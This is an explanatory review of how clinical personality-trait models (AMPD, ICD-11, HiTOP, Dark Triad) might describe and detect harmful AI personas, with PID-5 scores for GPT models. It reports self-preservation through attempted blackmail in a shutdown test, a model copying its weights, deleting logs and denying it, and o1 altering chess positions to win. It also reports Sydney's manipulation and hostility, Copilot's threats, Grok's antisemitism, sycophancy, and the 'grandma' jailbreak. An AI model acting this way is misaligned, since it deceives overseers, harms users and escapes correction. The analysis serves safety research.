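# Clinical Models of Personality Pathology as a Way to Describe and Detect Harmful AI Personas

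## What are dimensional models of personality pathology, and what is an AI persona?

A personality disorder is a lasting, inflexible way of thinking, feeling and relating to other people that causes serious trouble. Psychiatrists have long diagnosed these disorders by name, such as narcissistic, antisocial or borderline. Many now prefer to rate how strongly patients show a few broad traits, such as antagonism (using, deceiving and disregarding other people) and disinhibition (acting on impulse). Psychologists call this a dimensional model.

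Researchers have begun to use the same traits to describe language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model answers in a recognisable character, called its persona, which can become deceitful, callous or reckless, whether or not anyone intended it. If the clinical traits describe such personas well, they might help developers notice them early. However, few studies have applied the clinical models directly to AI. Much of the evidence comes from the Dark Triad, a set of scales from research on the general population that partly overlaps with the clinical traits.

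### From ten disorders to degrees

The handbook of American psychiatry, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), lists ten personality disorders. Each has a checklist of criteria, and a patient who meets enough of them is diagnosed with the disorder. For borderline personality disorder, a patient must meet at least five of nine criteria. A patient who meets four does not get the diagnosis, and two patients who do get it may have only one criterion in common.

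Patients also tend not to fit a single diagnosis. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Alternative DSM-5 Model for Personality Disorders* (2013), the typical patient who qualifies for one personality disorder often qualifies for others, and the right diagnosis is often "other specified or unspecified", which gives the next clinician very little information. Thimm, Jordan and Bach (2016), in *The Personality Inventory for DSM-5 Short Form (PID-5-SF)*, add that the diagnoses are unstable over time and don't cover a good deal of personality pathology, and that most of them have weak scientific support.

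A dimensional model avoids much of this by not sorting patients into separate types. If antagonism and anxiousness are separate scales, a patient can simply score high on both. Clinicians still need an arbitrary threshold to decide who gets a diagnosis, but they need only one, for severity.

The change has been slow. When the association published the fifth edition, DSM-5, in 2013, it kept the ten categories in the manual's main body (Section II) and put a dimensional scheme, the Alternative DSM-5 Model for Personality Disorders (AMPD), in Section III. Clark (2025), in *Wherefrom and Whither PD?*, thinks the delay was probably for the best, because neither researchers nor clinicians had fully vetted the model by then and most psychiatrists would have found it unfamiliar. Researchers have since vetted it in hundreds of studies.

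In 2024 Psychiatric News reported that a work group wanted to replace the named disorders with a single diagnosis, "personality disorder" (*DSM-5 Steering Committee Considers Dimensional Approach to Personality Disorders*). On 2 December 2026 Psychiatric News (2026) announced a public consultation on moving a simplified AMPD into Section II, where it would replace the current categories. Comments close on 15 January. The AMPD is still an alternative, though perhaps not for much longer, and the final version may differ from the one researchers have been using. *Personality Disorders Update*, an online summary of a draft proposal, describes a system close to the AMPD that puts more weight on impaired functioning.

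### The two halves of the AMPD

A clinician using the AMPD judges how badly the person functions (Criterion A) and which traits shape the person's problems (Criterion B).

Criterion A has four elements, two about the self and two about other people. Identity means a stable sense of who one is, with realistic self-esteem and some control over one's emotions. Self-direction is the ability to pursue sensible goals and live by workable standards. Empathy means understanding other people and seeing one's own effect on them. Intimacy means wanting and being able to form close, mutual relationships. The clinician rates the person from 0 (little or no impairment) to 4 (extreme impairment). On empathy, someone at level 0 understands others accurately in most situations. Someone at level 2 mostly does not notice, or does not care, how their behaviour affects others. Someone at level 4 pays almost no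 attention to other people's perspectives, except as a source of help or danger. A diagnosis requires at least moderate impairment (level 2).

Criterion B consists of 25 narrow traits, or facets, grouped into five broad domains. The domains are troublesome extremes of the "Big Five", the standard description of normal personality. For example, antagonism is extremely low agreeableness, and disinhibition is extremely low conscientiousness. Robert Krueger and colleagues developed the traits and a questionnaire, the Personality Inventory for DSM-5 (PID-5), whose 220 statements people rate as true or false of themselves. *Dispositional factors in the explanation of symptoms of depression, anxiety, health anxiety and COVID-19 Phobia* reprints the sample statements below, which come from a 36-item short form.

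| Domain (and its healthy opposite) | Facets that make up the domain score | Other facets in the domain | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative affectivity (emotional stability) | Emotional lability, anxiousness, separation insecurity | Submissiveness, perseveration, hostility | "I worry about almost everything" |
| Detachment (extraversion) | Withdrawal, intimacy avoidance, anhedonia (lack of pleasure) | Depressivity, restricted affectivity, suspiciousness | "I'm not interested in making friends" |
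| Antagonism (agreeableness) | Manipulativeness, deceitfulness, grandiosity | Callousness, attention seeking, hostility | "It's no big deal if I hurt other peoples' feelings" |
| Disinhibition (conscientiousness) | Irresponsibility, impulsivity, distractibility | Risk taking, lack of rigid perfectionism | "People would describe me as reckless" |
| Psychoticism (lucidity) | Unusual beliefs and experiences, eccentricity, perceptual dysregulation | None | "I have seen things that weren't really there" |

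Hostility sits under both negative affectivity and antagonism, and a few other facets also straddle two domains.

Everybody has some level of every trait. The American Psychiatric Association defines a trait as a tendency that shows itself fairly consistently over time and across situations. A clinician therefore can't infer impulsivity from one rash purchase, only from a pattern of such acts that sets the person apart from others. For a diagnosis of personality disorder, the pattern must also go back to adolescence or early adulthood, appear across much of the person's life, and not be better explained by drugs, another illness or the person's culture.

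The AMPD keeps six of the old named disorders but redefines each as a combination of traits. Antisocial personality disorder requires at least six of seven facets, four from antagonism (manipulativeness, deceitfulness, callousness and hostility) and three from disinhibition (irresponsibility, impulsivity and risk taking). Narcissistic personality disorder requires two facets, grandiosity and attention seeking, both from antagonism. Anyone who fits none of the six but has the impairment and at least one pathological trait receives the diagnosis "personality disorder – trait specified", with the traits listed. Clark argues that this last diagnosis would be enough on its own and that the six named disorders are a needless complication.

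The two criteria are less separate in practice than the design suggests. Thimm (2025), in *The associations between personality functioning (Criterion A) and pathological personality traits*, pooled 44 studies and found that overall impairment correlated with all five trait domains, from 0.44 for antagonism to 0.64 for detachment. Squaring those figures gives the share of variation in common, roughly 19% and 41%. The link with antagonism may be weakest because manipulative and grandiose people often get along well enough by their own standards, or because they do not report their failings, since most of the pooled studies measured functioning by questionnaire. In either case, a high antagonism score is a poor substitute for a diagnosis. Some psychiatrists, such as Aftab (2026) in *What Is Disordered in a Personality Disorder?*, locate the disorder in disturbed functioning and not in traits.

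### Scoring the PID-5

The questionnaire's scoring matters later because researchers also give it to language models. A respondent rates each statement from 0 ("very false or often false") to 3 ("very true or often true"). According to the list in *A head-to-head comparison of eight unique personality systems in predicting somatization phenomenon*, 16 of the 220 statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. For those, the scorer turns a 3 into a 0, a 2 into a 1 and so on. The scorer then averages the statements within each facet. The domain score is the average of three facet scores, according to *Personality Inventory for DSM-5 in China*.

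Manipulativeness, for example, has five statements. If a respondent answers 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2, the facet score is 10 ÷ 5 = 2.0. The antagonism score also includes deceitfulness and grandiosity, which have ten and six statements according to the item counts in *How are poor sleepers with other clinical conditions affected by maladaptive personality traits?*. If the deceitfulness answers add up to 14 and the grandiosity answers add up to 3, those facets score 1.4 and 0.5. The antagonism score is then (2.0 + 1.4 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 1.3.

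This recipe weights facets equally regardless of length, so one manipulativeness answer changes the antagonism score twice as much as one deceitfulness answer. It also leaves the 14 callousness statements out of the antagonism score, so a respondent could strongly agree with all of them and still score 1.3 on antagonism. This is a gap for work on harmful personas, because a study that reports only the five domain scores will miss a persona that is callous but not manipulative, deceitful or grandiose.

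A raw score of 1.3 is also hard to interpret without norms, because one can compare it only with the ends of the scale or with another respondent's score. NovoPsych, a company that supplies psychological tests to clinicians, converts scores on the 100-item short form into percentiles using data from a representative sample of American adults. It labels a score "elevated" from one standard deviation above the average (about the 84th percentile) and "clinically significant" from one and a half (about the 93rd). Domain scores on the 100-item form correlate at 0.96 to 0.98 with those on the full questionnaire, though these figures come from human respondents. Other short forms have 36, 34 and 25 items.

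The PID-5 has performed well in people. Its five-domain structure recurs across many countries, and its scores correlate with other personality measures as expected. But Clark notes that the supporting literature relies almost entirely on self-report. One review covered 229 studies of the traits, and 93% of them used only self-report. Clark also lists 13 traits that the PID-5 measures poorly. These include greed, domineering behaviour and rudeness, which would belong under antagonism, and norm-breaking, which would belong under disinhibition.

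### ICD-11 and HiTOP

The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* is the more important handbook outside the United States. Its eleventh edition, ICD-11, has already switched to a dimensional model, more thoroughly than the DSM, and has dropped the named disorders. A clinician first decides whether the patient has a personality disorder and, if so, whether it is mild, moderate or severe. Milder problems that fall below the threshold for a disorder are called "personality difficulty". (The severity labels differ by one step from the AMPD's, so "moderate impairment" in the AMPD corresponds to a "mild" disorder in ICD-11.) Harm to oneself or to others counts towards severity.

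Clinicians can then add traits, giving a full description such as "moderate personality disorder with dissociality and disinhibition". Dissociality is ICD-11's word for antagonism. Negative affectivity, detachment and disinhibition have the same names as in the AMPD. ICD-11 leaves out psychoticism because it files schizotypal disorder with schizophrenia. It instead includes anankastia, a rigid perfectionism with tight control over one's own feelings and behaviour. Clinicians can also record a "borderline pattern", which was included because it was the one old category that many of them did not want to lose. *International Assessment of DSM-5 and ICD-11 Personality Disorder Traits* (Bach, Kerber, Aluja and colleagues, 2020) tested the 36-item form of the PID-5, which covers all six domains from the two handbooks, with 18 facets and two statements for each.

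HiTOP, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, applies the same thinking to mental disorder in general. A consortium of researchers builds it from statistics on which problems occur together. Narrow symptoms and traits are at the bottom of the hierarchy, familiar syndromes are above them, and a handful of broad "spectra" are near the top. Two of the spectra closely resemble AMPD domains. Both are called "externalizing" because the problems are directed outwards, against people and rules, rather than inwards as anxiety or low mood. Antagonistic externalizing includes manipulativeness, callousness, grandiosity and narcissistic personality disorder. Disinhibited externalizing includes impulsivity, irresponsibility and addiction to drugs and alcohol. Antisocial behaviour belongs to both. The two spectra join at a higher level, so HiTOP can describe a general externalizing tendency as well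 as its two separable parts.

### The Dark Triad

In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams proposed the name "Dark Triad" for three unpleasant but ordinary traits: narcissism (a sense of superiority and entitlement), Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness together with thrill-seeking and impulsiveness). They were thinking more of students and colleagues than of patients. The traits are subclinical, which means that researchers study them at the levels found in the general population. They do not ask whether the person has trouble functioning, so the Dark Triad has no equivalent of Criterion A.

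The most convenient Dark Triad questionnaire is the Short Dark Triad (SD3), which Daniel Jones and Paulhus published in 2014. Respondents rate 27 statements, nine for each trait, from 1 to 5. The questionnaire takes a few minutes, which probably helps explain why AI researchers use it so often.

Most of what the SD3 measures falls under antagonism. Narcissism corresponds to grandiosity and attention seeking, and Machiavellianism to manipulativeness and deceitfulness with some callousness. Psychopathy is part callousness and part disinhibition. The SD3 as a whole fits disinhibition only partly, because the ideal Machiavellian plans ahead and keeps his temper, which is nearly the opposite of disinhibition. "Psychopathy" also has a slightly different meaning in the AMPD, where it is an optional specifier for antisocial personality disorder, used for patients who are also unusually free of anxiety,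 socially bold and attention seeking.

The Dark Triad has no scales for negative affectivity, detachment or psychoticism. An SD3 study of a language model can therefore show that a persona is scheming or vain, but not whether it is clinging, withdrawn or delusional. A PID-5 score also has no fixed SD3 equivalent, because the PID-5 runs from 0 to 3 and the SD3 from 1 to 5, and their similarly named scales use different statements.

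### Personas, and how they change

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue, using a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing by many kinds of people, after which it can continue a sermon or a ransom note about equally well. They then train it to answer as one character, usually a helpful and polite assistant, which is called the model's default persona. The word "persona" refers only to what appears in the answers. A persona is callous if its answers show no concern for anyone, whether or not anything inside the network resembles a feeling or the lack of one.

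Persona induction means deliberately giving a model a character. The easiest way is prompting. Someone instructs the model to answer as, for instance, a con artist who sees every customer as a mark, and the model responds in that voice. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation without the instruction starts from the default persona.

The effects of fine-tuning last longer. A developer trains the model on more examples, such as a few thousand replies in the con artist's voice, which adjusts the weights to make similar replies more likely. The new character then appears in later conversations without any instruction.

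Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text, and leaves its instructions and weights unchanged. To find a direction for deceitfulness, a researcher can record the activations at one layer while the model gives deceitful answers and again while it gives honest ones, then subtract the honest average from the deceitful average. The difference, *v*, is the direction. When the model later answers an unrelated question, the researcher replaces the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. If *v* captures deceitfulness well, a positive *α* makes the answers more deceitful and a negative *α* makes them less so. Too large a value usually produces nonsense. The effect ends when the researcher stops adding the direction.

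Persona drift is an unrequested move away from a model's default persona. It can happen during a long conversation or after further training. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on narrow, flawed material such as insecure code gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Fine-tuning can cause either induction or drift, depending on what the person training the model intended. A researcher who trains a model on cruel answers to make it cruel has induced a persona, whereas a model that becomes cruel after training on bad code, without the researcher intending it, has drifted. A user who talks a chatbot into playing a villain has also induced a persona, even if the chatbot's developer did not want that.

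Induction is much easier to study than drift, because the experimenter knows in advance which trait the persona should have and can check whether a questionnaire detects it. With drift, the developer does not know the trait in advance and has to recognise it from the replies alone. The clinical rule about patterns also applies to personas. One deceitful reply does not make a persona deceitful, just as one rash purchase does not make a person impulsive, so the evidence has to come from many replies to many different questions.

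## Which harmful AI behaviours do the clinical traits describe, and which do they miss?

The clinical traits best describe a persona whose manner is itself the problem, such as a chatbot that threatens users or begs them for affection. They are much worse at describing a model that does harm while remaining pleasant, as happens in several of the best-known failures of language models.

### The five domains in a model's conduct

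In *Alignment, the personality dimension*, a May 2026 opinion essay from The Open University, the physician Mark Burgin suggests what each of the five AMPD domains would mean for AI. He offers no data and departs from the manual in places. For example, he treats detachment as lack of empathy, and he puts endless work on an unsolvable problem under psychoticism, although in the AMPD it would be perseveration, a facet of negative affectivity. The mapping below keeps to the AMPD's own facets, but it is an analytic proposal and has not been validated as a coding scheme.

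Antagonism is the easiest domain to recognise in text. A manipulative persona exploits a user's guilt or loneliness, a deceitful one lies about what it has done, a hostile one insults and threatens, and a callous one shows no concern about harm. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a test in which one of Anthropic's Claude models had access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. In some runs the model attempted blackmail, which would count as manipulative and callous. But the mailbox held only eleven emails, and when asked whether this was an evaluation, Claude Opus said yes 65% of the time. A scenario that leads so obviously towards a crime may elicit a harmful persona that ordinary office work would not.

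Disinhibition matters most in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An impulsive agent might delete files without checking for a backup, and an irresponsible one might promise work and then drop it. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a collection of 20 case reports on AI behaviour, has examples of both traits. An agent called Hazel_OC had a promise rate of 94% and an execution rate of 31%. Over 30 days it received 76 ambiguous instructions, asked no clarifying questions, and interpreted 54% of the instructions correctly. These figures come from the agent's own posts on a social platform, which Jeong places at the lowest of four levels of evidence. Jeong also attributes the missing questions to training that rewards a model for seeming competent, rather than to impulsivity.

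A detached persona gives cold or formulaic replies to a person in distress, such as answering a grieving user with only a helpline number. Detachment is easy to confuse with callousness, which belongs to antagonism and would include telling that user to stop whining. Some detachment is safer than none, so developers need a target range for this domain rather than the lowest possible score. For example, most developers would probably prefer a chatbot that declines to be a user's girlfriend, even though it shows more intimacy avoidance than one that agrees.

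Negative affectivity would appear as volatile or pleading talk, such as sudden swings from affection to anger or appeals to the user not to leave. Psychoticism would appear as claims that are out of touch with reality, such as that the model has a body or a secret mission. The AMPD lists grandiosity under antagonism, so a grandiose claim would indicate psychoticism only if it were also delusional, like "I control every computer on Earth" rather than "I am better than you."

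### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft gave some users early access to a chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, in its search engine, Bing. Users soon posted strange conversations with it, and Willison (2023) quotes several at length in *Bing*.

In one conversation, a user asked Bing's chatbot for cinema times for the second *Avatar* film. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because the year was 2022. When the user objected, it blamed the user's phone and then the user's character. In another, a user pointed out that the chatbot could not remember earlier conversations. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions, asked for its opinion of him. The columnist Kevin Roose described his two hours with it in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, and Fortune (2023) quotes some of its declarations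 to him. A journalist at Tom's Hardware asked it about its enemies.

| What Sydney wrote or did | Facet (domain) | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| "You have not been a good user" | Hostility (antagonism, negative affectivity) | The user had corrected the year |
| Went on insisting that it was 2022 | Perseveration (negative affectivity) | The user had corrected the year several times |
| Told the user to apologise, change the subject or leave | Manipulativeness (antagonism) | The user had asked how to regain its trust |
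| "It makes me feel sad and scared" | Anxiousness (negative affectivity) | The user had asked how forgetting made it feel |
| "My rules are more important than not harming you" | Callousness (antagonism) | Von Hagen had asked which of the two mattered more |
| Could "harm them back in retaliation" | Hostility (antagonism, negative affectivity) | The journalist had asked who had harmed it and what it wanted to do about it |
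| "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" | Separation insecurity (negative affectivity) | It had declared its love for Roose |
| Urged Roose to leave his wife | Manipulativeness (antagonism) | It had declared its love for Roose |

The resulting persona is high in antagonism and negative affectivity and very low in detachment, since it pressed for closeness nobody had asked for. Dark Triad scales would cover its threats but not its pleading.

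The right-hand column weakens some of the codings. A chatbot that predicts likely text will often describe feelings when asked about its feelings, and name enemies when asked about its enemies. Roose had asked about a "shadow self", the repressed dark side of a person, although by his account the declaration of love was unprompted. The cinema conversation is better evidence, because that user only wanted to know when a film was showing. Hostility has the firmest support of all the facets.

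The table deliberately omits deceitfulness. Sydney told one user that it stored all its past conversations, offered to recall the last one and then produced an empty box. From a person this would be a lie, but a language model may simply have generated a plausible sentence that happened to be false. The mistake about the year can also be explained without deceit, because the hidden instructions gave 2021 as the end of the model's built-in knowledge.

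Users also posted these conversations because they were strange. They show that Sydney could be hostile to different people about different things, but without a count of the ordinary conversations, we can't tell how hostile it typically was. Another coder might disagree with some of the labels. For example, the demand for an apology, coded here as manipulation, could be coded as hostility instead.

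### Copilot's "SupremacyAGI"

A year later Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot. In February 2024 a Reddit user found a message that made it act like a tyrant. As Understanding AI recounts, the user asked whether they could still call it Copilot, because they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the law requiring them to worship it. Neither the name nor the law existed, but Copilot played along.

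One typical reply included the words "I am your superior and your master", which show grandiosity. Another threatened a user with "pain, torture, and death", which shows hostility and probably callousness. TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it* quotes a reply that claimed control over the user's devices and thoughts and an "army of drones, robots, and cyborgs", which fits unusual beliefs, a trait in the psychoticism domain. Windows Central reproduces a passage in which SupremacyAGI "surpassed human intelligence and became self-aware", but it reads as a story told by somebody else, so it is weaker evidence about the persona. Grandiosity is the nearest facet to the demand for worship, but not an exact match, and Clark lists domineering behaviour among the traits that the PID-5 measures poorly.

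Windows Central quoted a post announcing that Sydney was back. Both personas were antagonistic, but these SupremacyAGI replies contain none of Sydney's fear or pleading. The facets distinguish the two personas, whereas a single "toxicity" score would probably have flagged both.

The grandiosity was already in the user's message, so finding it in the replies is weak evidence about Copilot. The threats are more informative because the message did not mention torture. Researchers coding an induced persona should give less weight to traits that the user wrote into the prompt. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), no study that describes a language model's state in psychiatric terms has produced that state through events alone, without some text in the input describing it.

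The Daily Dot reports a related conversation in which a user objected that Copilot's emojis could cause them physical harm. Copilot replied "I don't care if you live or die" and, a little later, "You are my pet." The user's complaint did not introduce this callousness, whereas the first prompt did introduce the grandiosity. Microsoft called the replies "an exploit, not a feature", but *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports that it still investigated them.

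### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, xAI's model Grok began posting antisemitic comments and graphic descriptions of rape on the social network X. When a user offered it two names, it chose "MechaHitler" and then used the name in other conversations. The episode lasted about 16 hours.

Hostility and callousness both fit Grok's behaviour. But no AMPD facet covers hatred of an ethnic group, which is an attitude, not a trait, and a polite bigot might get an ordinary antagonism score. Grok was also inconsistent. It praised Hitler when users baited it, then called him a genocidal monster when they followed up.

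xAI blamed an unauthorised change that had added instructions to the model's input, including one not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and another to keep things engaging. Understanding AI suggests that the bot's access to a live feed of posts made matters worse, because the attention given to MechaHitler became part of the text it was continuing. The version of Grok on xAI's own website did not change. A clinician expects a trait to follow a person from one setting to another, whereas this persona stayed with one account.

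### Failures that the traits describe poorly

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users and flatter them rather than tell them the truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it made the model too sycophantic. The following month Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, began a conversation with GPT-4o about the number pi. Over several weeks the chatbot told him his mathematical ideas were powerful enough to break all known computer encryption. The ideas were worthless, but Brooks stayed up late trying to warn computer scientists about them.

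Submissiveness, a facet of negative affectivity, captures part of this. A submissive person gives way to other people's wishes, and a sycophantic model drops a correct answer when the user objects. But GPT-4o went further by volunteering praise and raising Brooks's hopes of becoming a millionaire. A study that reports only domain scores would miss even the part that submissiveness captures, because those scores leave out submissiveness, just as they leave out callousness.

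Very low antagonism doesn't identify a flatterer either, because the lowest possible PID-5 score is 0. A model that denies every antagonistic statement gets that score whether it is sincerely kind or too agreeable. A flatterer might even belong at the high end of the scale, since the AMPD's definition of manipulativeness includes using charm and ingratiation to get what one wants. The compliments given to Brooks could be submissive or manipulative depending on their purpose, which can't be determined from the replies.

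Some of the harm also depends on the combination of user and model. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) defines "AI psychosis" as the appearance or worsening of psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged interaction with an AI system, and refers to a "technological folie à deux", a delusion shared by two parties. In an experiment by researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, a simulated user mentioned that relatives were worried about them, and the model Qwen replied, "You're touching the edges of something real." The same words would be harmless if said to a novelist about a draft, but a trait profile of the model leaves out the user and so misses this difference.

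Fabricated facts fit the clinical traits even less well. In Microsoft's launch demonstration, Bing summarised the finances of the clothing company Lululemon and gave earnings per share of $1.65, when the true figure was $2.00. The nearest facets are deceitfulness and unusual beliefs, but nothing suggests that Bing was trying to mislead, and a wrong earnings figure is hardly a delusion. Willison explains that a language model can state an invented fact with complete confidence. Its helpful tone doesn't change when a number is wrong, so a rater looking for traits has no sign of the error.

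Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the intended task. In a chess experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's model o1 illegally changed the positions of the pieces to win. Jeong lists a similar case in which o3 and DeepSeek R1 altered the game's files. A person who did this would be cheating, so a rater might reasonably code it as deceitfulness. But the models may have done it simply because they were told to win and nothing ruled out changing the files. Norm-breaking would be a better label than deceit, but it is another trait that the PID-5 measures poorly.

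Clinical traits can also miss polite assistance with a dangerous request. In one well-known trick, users asked a chatbot to play their grandmother, who had once worked in a napalm factory. The persona could be warm while the content was dangerous, so someone who coded only traits would not flag it.

Hidden goals are perhaps the most worrying gap. The trait of deceitfulness covers them in principle, but a rater can code only what is visible, and successful deception looks like honesty. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025), a catalogue of AI "dysfunctions", cites a test by Apollo Research in which a model copied its own weights to another server, deleted the logs and in most runs denied knowing about it. The researchers could call this deceit because they had a record of the model's actions, but a rater who saw only the conversation might have judged the model conscientious.

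### Psychopathia Machinalis

Watson and Hessami tried to name such failures directly. They gathered known problems, such as invented facts and reward hacking, from the research literature. They then collected public reports of odd AI behaviour from laboratories, journalists and blogs, looked for recurring patterns, and organised these like a psychiatric manual. Finally, they revised the categories to reduce overlap. They kept a dysfunction only if it was persistent, significantly impaired the system's functioning or its alignment with human intentions, and had a plausible cause specific to AI.

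Watson and Hessami describe 32 AI dysfunctions on seven axes and give each dysfunction a Latin name, diagnostic criteria, a human parallel and a risk rating. They stress that the psychiatric language is an analogy and that they do not claim machines suffer.

The catalogue covers much of what the traits miss. It lists inventing facts as "Synthetic Confabulation", putting a user's comfort ahead of the truth as "Parasitic Hyperempathy", and sharing a delusion with a user as "Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome". It also has a category for hiding abilities and another for harmful behaviour that spreads between systems, which would not belong in a model of human personality. Watson and Hessami illustrate this spread with a malicious prompt that copied itself from one AI email assistant to the next. The catalogue includes reward hacking as a possible cause of a dysfunction, but not as a dysfunction itself.

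The category is so broad that some of its examples have nothing to do with a persona. One is a software bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Another is the faulty code that lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Because the category also covers faults like these, it does little to help a developer tell whether a chatbot's character has changed.

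The categories also overlap, as critics said the old personality disorders did. Watson and Hessami illustrate each dysfunction with a reported incident, and eight of the 32 illustrations come from Bing's chatbot, Sydney. Three of the eight cite the same newspaper article by Roose. Dimensional models were meant to avoid giving one patient so many diagnoses, and a profile on a few traits describes most of Sydney's conduct more simply.

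Most of the evidence for the categories comes from one small pilot study. Twelve professional colleagues read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose the best of three labels for each. On average, 83.8% of them chose the most popular label. Random guessing would have produced an average of about 48%, because the most popular of three labels usually gets more than a third of the votes.

The colleagues clearly did better than guessing, but the test was easy. They never had to choose among all 32 dysfunctions, and each label came with a plain explanation that sometimes echoed the incident description. For example, one description ended with "showing a fragmented sense of self", and one of its three labels was explained as "Inconsistent or fragmented sense of identity". Agreement on such an item mostly reflects the similar wording.

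Watson and Hessami also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. One pair of self-described experts reached κ = 0.70. With three labels, p_e is roughly one third, so the two probably agreed on about 16 of the 20 incidents. Three of the twelve participants called themselves experts, which makes three possible pairs, and the study reports κ for one of them.

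The pilot did not test whether the dysfunctions occur together as the seven axes imply, although HiTOP is based on that kind of evidence. It also did not test whether a diagnosis predicts what a system will do next. Some of the examples are weak. The most extreme dysfunction, "Übermenschal Ascendancy", is supposed to mean that an AI has invented new values and discarded human constraints, but the example is an agent doing tax research that decided to report its findings to the tax authorities and tried to do so through outdated software. One reference is an unfinished placeholder. Watson and Hessami call for much more empirical testing.

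### Sorting by cause

Jeong objects to any scheme that sorts failures by their symptoms, and the objection applies to clinical traits as much as to Watson and Hessami's catalogue. Two models may both invent facts but need different repairs, because one was trained on data containing errors and the other was instructed to answer regardless of confidence. Different symptoms may also share a cause. Training that rewards appearing competent may produce both an agent that never asks questions and an agent that never keeps promises.

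*M-CARE* therefore groups its 20 cases by where the trouble seems to arise, for example in training, instructions or accumulated context. This grouping would be more useful to an engineer than a trait profile if the causes were known, but most are not. By Jeong's own grading, only one case rests on a controlled experiment. Eleven rest on partly controlled observation, and eight, all from Hazel_OC, rest on self-reports or anecdote.

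In the controlled experiment, competitive instructions cut Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate in a game from 95% to 20%. A rater who saw only the moves might have called the model antagonistic. The experimenters had also seen it play without the instructions, so they knew that deleting a few lines of text would restore cooperation. A model made uncooperative by fine-tuning would instead need retraining.

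## What do models score on clinical personality questionnaires?

A researcher can give a chatbot a questionnaire and score the answers as if a person had filled it in, instead of coding the chatbot's conversations. Most researchers who do this use Big Five or Dark Triad questionnaires. Only one study appears to have used the PID-5 on models in their default state.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the PID-5

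*Mind the (AI) Gap* (Hamalwa, 2024) tested four OpenAI models on all 220 statements: the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106 and Instruct), and GPT-4. Hamalwa sent the statements in batches of ten, repeated the instructions with every batch, and compared the scores with published averages from a representative sample of people. The table shows ten of the 25 facets, on the PID-5's scale from 0 to 3.

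| Facet | ChatGPT | Turbo 1106 | Turbo Instruct | GPT-4 | People: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulativeness | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 (0.67) |
| Deceitfulness | 1.70 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 (0.54) |
| Grandiosity | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.83 | 0.67 | 0.82 (0.58) |
| Callousness | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.40 (0.50) |
| Hostility | 1.50 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.91 (0.67) |
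| Impulsivity | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 0.77 (0.57) |
| Anxiousness | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 1.02 (0.73) |
| Emotional lability | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2.43 | 1.86 | 0.94 (0.74) |
| Suspiciousness | 1.43 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.95 (0.58) |
| Eccentricity | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.15 | 0.82 (0.76) |

All four models scored more than one standard deviation above the average person on anxiousness and emotional lability. Their antagonism scores varied widely, even between two versions in one product line, so a developer who tested one would have learned very little about the other. Turbo 1106 had a domain score of 0.74 and Turbo Instruct 1.74, mostly because of deceitfulness and manipulativeness. Hamalwa compares these with a human domain average of 0.61, but that figure comes from 43 statements and the models' scores from 21. Averaging people's scores on the same three facets used for the models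 gives 0.71. By its own answers, Turbo 1106 was therefore about as antagonistic as an ordinary person, and Turbo Instruct was far more so.

Some of the gap may be due to chance. Hamalwa set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to 1 "for varied responses", and does not report repeating the test. ChatGPT also scored exactly 2.0 on five facets, which together contain 46 statements. A model that answered "sometimes or somewhat true" almost regardless of the statement would produce scores like these.

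Hamalwa read the profiles of ChatGPT and Turbo Instruct as resembling borderline and schizotypal personality disorder, and GPT-4's as tending towards borderline and paranoid. GPT-4's scores don't support this reading. Suspiciousness is the core of paranoid personality disorder, and GPT-4 scored slightly below the average person on it. For borderline personality disorder, the AMPD requires at least four of seven facets to be elevated, including at least one of impulsivity, risk taking and hostility. If "elevated" means at least one standard deviation above the average, which is NovoPsych's cut-off, GPT-4 had only three elevated facets (anxiousness, emotional lability and separation insecurity), and none of them was impulsivity, risk taking or hostility.

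By the same cut-off, Turbo Instruct's traits do fit borderline and schizotypal disorder, as well as narcissistic disorder, which Hamalwa does not mention. But these traits meet only Criterion B. A diagnosis also requires impaired functioning (Criterion A), which Hamalwa did not assess, and a pattern that has lasted since adolescence, which one pass through a questionnaire cannot show. Hamalwa does acknowledge that models lack a human developmental history.

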